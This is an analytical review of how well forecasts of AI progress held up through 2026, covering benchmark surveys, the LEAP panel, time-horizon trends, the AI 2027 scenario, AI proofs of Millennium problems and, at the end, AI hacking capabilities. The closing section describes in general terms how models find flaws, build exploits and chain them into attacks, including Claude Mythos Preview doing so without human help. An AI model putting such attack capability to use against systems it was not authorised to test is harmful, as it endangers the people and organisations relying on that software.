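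The success on RE-Bench was partly luck. Its scores average several tasks with different upper limits, and the highest possible average is about 1.82. Some participants forecast more than that, apparently without checking the limit. The actual score of 1.13 came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise in the rating for hacking and 65% for autonomy, and both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, from medium to high, which the median forecaster had thought only 30% likely. That is a small surprise, at 1.7 bits. In their written explanations, many forecasters made a more specific error by doubting that a model could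 give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could. Many also doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, which was probably right. A company's rating is also partly a policy decision, so forecasters had to predict OpenAI's judgement as well as its technology.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate in the survey. The organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple within a year. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for perhaps $3 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, which few had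 thought possible.

Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The forecasters with the highest estimates had expected job losses and safety fears to get far more attention.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on this survey as people who expected them later. Some in the later group may expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think that benchmarks are weak evidence of how close such machines are. A good score on the survey therefore cannot settle the dispute between the near-danger and normal-technology views.

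### Superforecasters, domain experts and the public

The 2022 tournament offers the cleanest comparison between superforecasters and AI experts. Participants forecast the Mathematical Olympiad result and scores on MMLU, the MATH test and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. On average, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four results together amounted to about 15 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. Adding the results somewhat overstates the surprise for both groups, because better models improved all four scores at once.

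In the same tournament, superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better forecasts of AI may reflect optimism about their own field more than superior judgement. Across all the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

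The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, follows all three groups for three years. Its second round, in August and September 2025, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median from the panel therefore doesn't show how widely views ranged, although nearly all of them fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

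LEAP's forecasts about programming soon proved too low. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best model would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Economic forecasts were also too low, though by a smaller margin. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

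The panel forecast time horizons in the spring of 2026, when the faster trend was well known. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, which was the pace from 2019 to 2025, even though METR's estimates since 2024 pointed to four months or less.

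Their longer-term forecasts implied an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, which is less than one and a half doublings short of eight, so models would reach eight hours in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every seven months. The superforecasters were now slightly ahead of the experts, after being well behind in the 2022 tournament, so neither group has been reliably better at forecasting AI.

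The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Cowen's estimate now looks much better than Silver's, although matching skilled forecasters is easier than matching the best.

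### The misreported LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported one of LEAP's early results as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to that date, then estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress was 23%.

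A scenario's expected share of the vote is different from its probability of winning. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most of the others will choose the moderate one, which leaves the rapid scenario no chance of winning. Another might see a 23% chance that everybody will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can reasonably answer 23%, and the published average does not show which view the experts held.

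The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after the pseudonymous writer titotal explained the mistake. The revised text says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that panellists could choose nothing slower than the slow scenario, which already described AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A co-author replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower worlds. That is a fair defence, but it means that a panellist who chose "slow" might have expected anything from strong progress to almost none. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons, test scores and revenue do not have these problems, because LEAP asked for numbers.

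### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

Cotra's January 2026 forecast, a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, shows how much depends on the choice of trend. If a horizon starts at h₀ hours and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

horizon = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026, the longest horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the average pace since 2019, it would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, it would reach about 48 hours. If it kept up its 2025 pace of doubling about every three and a half months, it would reach about 66 hours.

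Cotra's median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months, about halfway between the long-run pace and the newer one. Planned Obsolescence gave the 20th percentile as 15 hours and the 80th as probably about 40. If the pace of the previous two years had continued, the result would have been above the 80th percentile, so Cotra had in effect given that continuation less than a one-in-five chance.

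The first new measurement, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, came within weeks. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, doubling every seven months would have given 6.4 hours, and doubling every four months 7.7. The estimate was higher than both, but its 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, included them, so the measurement alone could not show which trend was right.

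Other evidence made Cotra take the 12-hour estimate seriously. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, though it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four on all six attempts. A horizon of 12 hours in February makes the original forecast unlikely to hold, because after another ten months the horizon would reach 32 hours at the slow pace and 68 at the fast one. Cotra raised the forecast for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

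In May METR measured the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon had been about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give the Mythos preview a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio varies between models and METR changed its task suite between the two measurements. METR also considers that suite unreliable above 16 hours, and Cotra had warned in January that METR would need new tasks even to measure 24 hours. Forecasters may therefore never be able to score the original forecast precisely, but the evidence suggests it was too low.

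Cotra also gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, which looks too low given that the first two had passed $100 billion by July. Cotra put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year at 10%. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could do this when it evaluated the model. If the year ends without full automation, the result will carry only 0.15 bits of surprise under Cotra's forecast, so it will be very weak evidence about whether 10% was sensible.

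### Scenario writers and company leaders

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by pace. If the scenario has a change taking 12 months and it actually takes 24, the pace is 50%. In February 2026 the project estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. Being somewhat behind does not count heavily against the scenario, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI 2027* that they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI but that their median dates were later.

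The grade depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the project thought gave computing too much weight, so it averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%.

The time-horizon prediction received two grades because the project had published a faulty graph. Progress in 80% horizons was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that was supposed to have produced it. After tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the faulty graph showed four hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that an eightfold rise could happen that year. The rise did not happen that year, but by May 2026 the horizon was more than seven times as long as GPT-5's,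 on METR's revised suite.

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the increase came from a change in the questions, because they had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which had predicted faster progress than occurred. By November they thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, based on their reading of new evidence from Anthropic.

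The scenario's worst predictions were about people and governments. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names public concern about AI as its biggest measured error. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen, and that the leading American company would be better protected against intruders than Anthropic and OpenAI actually were. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The 2021 scenario correctly predicted chatbots that would write notes to themselves and later act as agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Someone who has been right about models for five years may therefore have no special insight into how governments will treat them.

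The heads of AI companies tended to predict dates that were too early. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Three of these were that AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk), and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was a much older forecast about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

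A success rate of one in five seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, mostly because the two sources score forecasts differently. The Ledger counts a forecast as missed once its date has passed, even if the event happens three months later, whereas Todd looks at how late it was. Amodei's forecast about code, for example, missed its deadline, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. Leaders also tend to announce dates without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a missed date was a confident prediction or a hopeful guess.

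### An ability that no questionnaire covered

Forecasters asked mostly about test scores, but some of the most striking work of 2026 was not part of any test. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, had translated all of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, or nearly 50,000 lines a day.

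This shows that a correct forecast of time horizons can still leave people unprepared, though it doesn't count as a capability surprise in the sense used here because nobody had given a probability for it. A reader who knew only that models succeeded half the time on tasks of 12 or 20 hours would hardly have expected one to rewrite half a million lines of code. Cotra had noticed the same discrepancy in March, when agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

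Cotra's explanation is that such tasks have unusually precise specifications. The old version of Bun already defined what the new version had to do. METR's tasks are less precisely specified, and most office work is even less so. The rewrite is therefore strong evidence about how well AI can convert existing software, but weaker evidence about how well it can build something whose requirements are still unclear.

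### Where forecasts were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. They underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which can grow very quickly while remaining small relative to the whole economy. Todd may have overcorrected, with a median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026. He thinks this is the only one of his forecasts that might prove too optimistic.

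Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs were the most clearly premature. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results. Running a business requires at least as much, so anyone who expected AI to do that reliably by late 2026 was also too early. Cotra was more cautious in January, predicting that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but probably not a wedding for 100.

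### Why the forecasts missed

The most common error was mixing an old, slow trend with a new, fast one, as Todd and Cotra did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the doubling time used by the AI Futures Project from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

Averaging was a reasonable response to a few months of unusual data, but an average can describe a future that nobody thinks likely. If a forecaster gives equal chances to a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, then by Cotra's arithmetic the horizon should end the year near either 18 or 48 hours. A median of about 30 hours is defensible, but a sensible range has to include both outcomes. Cotra's upper figure of about 40 hours excluded the 48-hour outcome, which was a bigger mistake than the median.

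Forecasters also treated S-shaped score curves as straight lines. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. Straight-line forecasts are most misleading on new, hard benchmarks, where early scores are low and predicting a gain of a few points seems cautious.

Several forecasts were less accurate because they started from outdated benchmark scores. During the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72% and on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Some participants still based their forecasts on the earlier scores.

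Economic and political forecasts suffered more from a lack of data. Forecasters could base benchmark predictions on earlier scores, but they had no comparable record of how voters or governments react to rapidly improving AI. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory. That should improve forecasts of revenue and the use of AI at work, but it will help less in predicting how a government will respond to an unprecedented event.

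Todd had corrected both of his main errors by the end of 2025. LEAP's experts had apparently not made the same correction, since their median forecast in spring 2026 still implied a doubling only every seven months.

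## Mathematics: problems expected to stand for decades

The largest error in the forecasting record concerns mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 said that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. They were thinking of something like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. Between September and November 2026, AI solved two more and half of another, in one case working closely with a mathematician.

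### What forecasters expected

In 2025, LEAP's panel answered an easier version of the question: whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

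These forecasts imply similar chances for the near future, though they sound very different. An expert who spread the 20% evenly over the roughly five years to the end of 2030 would give each year about 4%. A researcher with a median of 2054 and a constant yearly chance would also have given about 4% to the period between the survey and September 2026. An event with a 4% chance carries 4.6 bits of surprise, a little less than the Mathematical Olympiad result carried for superforecasters. Most people probably thought later years were more likely, which would make the surprise larger.

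Forecasts for FrontierMath, whose hard problems have known answers, were also far too low. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's 2026 forecast was wrong by a factor of about 33 in odds, compared with 2.8 for the worst benchmark forecast in the 2025 survey. A close look at the models of the time would not have prevented the error, because according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, they had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, and less than 70% seemed within their reach.

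### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and meteorologists use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The prize problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or "blowup", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the friction within a fluid, tends to smooth out the flow, so a blowup would have to overcome it.

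On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a vortex that forms when a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The vortex spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. An infinite force would trivially produce infinite speed, so the fluid's own motion has to cause the breakdown. Several terms in the equations therefore become enormous but cancel precisely enough to keep the external force smooth. The equations don't account for the molecules that make up real fluids, and the result has no immediate practical use.

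About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The approach came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to layer infinitely many smooth solutions so that the combination blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces could add up to a rough one, which the prize problem does not allow. The AI systems found a way to avoid this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

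Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also built on their method. They had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year and solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of their progress. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the sessions helped to improve its models. If the drafts did help, OpenAI's result is weaker evidence of what AI can discover independently, though OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Williams (2026) reports in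 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that it makes complete mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The prize problem asks for a proof that it does, and that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first half, for the "pure" theory without matter particles. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas,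 Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that OpenAI had not given proper credit to the earlier human work behind the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is older and more famous. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow but appear at irregular intervals. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to roughly the square root of the number. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, it implies that a standard estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of what is now called the Riemann zeta function. He proposed that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line.

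In August Anthropic asked Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic said in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros lie within a narrower band around the line.

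Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof extends a method Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem, so Anthropic was not strictly wrong about the August techniques, but it gave no indication in its post that a proof was three months away. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code, which also prove a generalisation of the hypothesis, but no conventional paper.

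Three of the seven Millennium problems remain entirely open, according to a November report by Yam News. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The Hodge conjecture is a problem in geometry, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns the fractions that solve certain cubic equations. OpenAI has published partial results on both conjectures. The mass gap, a fourth Millennium problem, is also unproved.

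### A counterexample in five pages

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades but was not a Millennium Prize problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. Its result is easier to explain than the others.

The problem concerns rules that turn one infinite list of numbers into another. In each list, the squares of the numbers' sizes must add up to a finite total, which gives the list a definite length. These lists form a Hilbert space, in which mathematicians can measure angles as well as lengths. Each rule must preserve addition and multiplication by a number, and it must not lengthen any list by more than some fixed factor.

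A subspace is a collection of lists that contains all the sums and multiples of its members. It is closed if it contains every list that its members get arbitrarily close to, and invariant if the rule never moves a list out of it. The whole space and the list of zeros alone are always invariant. The problem is whether every rule has at least one other closed invariant subspace.

For finite lists with at least two entries, the answer is yes. The rule always just multiplies some nonzero list by a number, and the multiples of that list form an invariant subspace. Infinite lists are harder because there may be no such list. For example, there is none for the "shift" rule, which moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front. But the lists that begin with zero still form an invariant subspace, because they begin with zero after the shift too.

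A counterexample must not confine any list in this way. Suppose someone starts with any list that isn't all zeros, applies the rule repeatedly, and combines the results by adding them and multiplying them by numbers. Those combinations, together with every list they approach, form a closed invariant subspace. For a counterexample, that subspace must be the whole space, so the combinations must come arbitrarily close to every list in it. The shift is not a counterexample because if the starting list begins with zero, every combination does too, and none can come close to a list beginning with 1.

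*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes Claude's counterexample as many small shifting blocks stacked together. If the blocks worked separately, lists with entries in only one block would stay in that block and form an invariant subspace. The blocks must therefore interact so that no starting list remains confined to part of the space.

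In the 1970s and 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which lists have lengths but the angles between them may not be defined. Angles are always defined in Hilbert spaces, so the answer there could have been different. Enflo posted a preprint in 2023 arguing that every rule on a Hilbert space has such a subspace, but the Hilbert space counterexample shows that this is false.

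### What a proof checker establishes

Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but people must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In the invariant subspace problem, omitting the word "closed" would make the answer an easy yes, because the combinations of a list's successive results always form an invariant subspace and never fill the whole space. Go Check Yourself tested for this omission and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces. It also rebuilt the proof independently, and all three checking programs it used accepted the proof.

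The Riemann proof needed more elaborate checks because nobody could read it all. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. They examined an inert copy, in case malicious code in the original could interfere. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result, as long as standard set theory is sound.

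An error would have to survive all of this, so the Riemann proof is more secure than many proofs that human referees have accepted. The speed also depended on years of human preparation. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians spending eight hours a day at a workshop writing definitions and smaller results for a Lean proof of the prime number theorem. Anyone can reuse this work, so each project makes later ones easier.

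Some researchers now wait for Lean to verify their results before publishing them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge released three checked results in September but held back a fourth, on a simpler problem related to Navier–Stokes, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

### How many problems the models tried

A list of solved problems that omits the failures can make AI look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's September effort began with the six Millennium problems then open and a few others. After its agents solved a problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The effort solved one of the six, but the other five did not get a full trial.

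On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code. People still have to check the others for mistakes such as sign errors.

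Hundreds of successes in 4,000 attempts are not necessarily surprising. A forecaster who gave each problem a 5% chance would have expected 200, and the actual total was less than twice that. The number of attempts can't explain the Millennium results in the same way, because the Clay Institute fixed that list in 2000 and only six of the problems were still open. Solving two and a half of them within three months is much stronger evidence that forecasters misjudged AI's ability, though the results are not independent.

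Automated proof checking makes large numbers of attempts useful. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The checker discards the failures, so nobody has to search through thousands of bad proofs to find the few good ones.

The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem rather than just guessing repeatedly, and OpenAI passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. It also asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up, so it did not need to guess the answer in advance. Epoch AI now has a test, FrontierMath Erdős, that should make such efforts easier to compare. It gives every system a fixed budget to prove or disprove 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026.

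### Why forecasters expected a wider gap

Todd's 7% reflected both his low forecast for FrontierMath and the wide gap he expected between finding known answers and producing new insights. Existing methods can solve a problem with a known answer, but an open problem might need a method that nobody has invented. A model could therefore be excellent at solving problems with known answers while making no progress on open ones.

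That was a reasonable view in 2025. Epoch AI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that October and found it helpful for research but limited in creativity. Much more evidence against a wide gap had emerged by the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge had used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

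The gap may have been narrower than it looked, because open problems differ in how much new thinking they require. Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. By 2023 he and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a version of the equations for fluids without viscosity could blow up under a rough force. Someone following their work could have seen that the prize problem was becoming easier to attack, but the December 2024 survey asked AI researchers, few of whom would have been specialists in fluid equations.

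This dependence on earlier work doesn't excuse the forecasts, since human mathematicians also build on what others have done. But if problems such as P versus NP turn out to need an entirely new approach, success on problems where a promising method already exists is weaker evidence that AI will solve them.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want. A hard problem is partly valuable because people develop new ideas while trying to solve it, and a company that pursues only the answer may produce a proof without developing those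 ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight, so by their definition AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the hypothesis is true however "proof" is defined, and anyone can rely on it in further work.

The results are still surprising despite this objection, because forecasters were asked when AI would solve a famous problem and most thought it very unlikely by 2026. But the objection does limit what we can conclude from the results. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. That claim is too broad if mathematics also includes deciding which questions matter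 and building theories that others can use, because the 2026 results are much weaker evidence about those abilities.

People can understand some AI proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked out how the October proof works, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Alpöge plans to write a proper explanation of the Riemann proof and expects others to shorten it greatly. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne discuss the proof.

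## Hacking and codebreaking: tests, incidents and disputed claims

Claims about hacking and codebreaking are much harder to check than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which anyone with enough computing power can recheck because Alpöge released the code. The people who have evidence about hacking and codebreaking often have good reasons to keep it secret. Public tests show that during 2026 frontier models became far better at exploiting software flaws and at taking over simulated company networks, but it is less clear that they became much better at finding flaws. Two of the year's most alarming claims rest mainly on the word of officials and companies: that an AI model broke into nearly all of the US government's classified systems, and that AI found weaknesses in encryption now in use. There is very little public evidence for the first claim and considerably more for the second.

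### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

An intrusion usually takes several skills, though news reports often describe hacking as one. Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain damaged picture. Recognizing that the crash reveals a security flaw is called vulnerability discovery. Someone must then turn the flaw into an exploit, so that opening the picture gives an intruder control of the computer. The intruder still controls only one machine, and reaching a company's payroll records undetected may take dozens more steps.

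Tests of AI models measure these skills separately. In many benchmarks, the model gets a description of a known flaw and must produce an exploit. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a whole attack.

Better discovery of flaws helps defenders directly, because they can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Attackers benefit more than defenders from better exploit-building, though it also helps defenders confirm which flaws are serious.

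### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release widely. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had also combined several flaws into longer attacks, all without human help.

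Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried mainly about the model's skill at building exploits and joining them into complete attacks, and less about its skill at finding flaws.

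Most outsiders could not test these statements because the model's release was restricted. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early critic who said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Some who had first warned about the model became less certain. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, responding in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to a complaint that his explainer video had been too alarmist, said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

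Restricting a model's release can only delay public access to similar capabilities. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. If that gap persisted, open-weight models would roughly match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026.

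### What "seven months ahead of trend" means

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assembled the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line.

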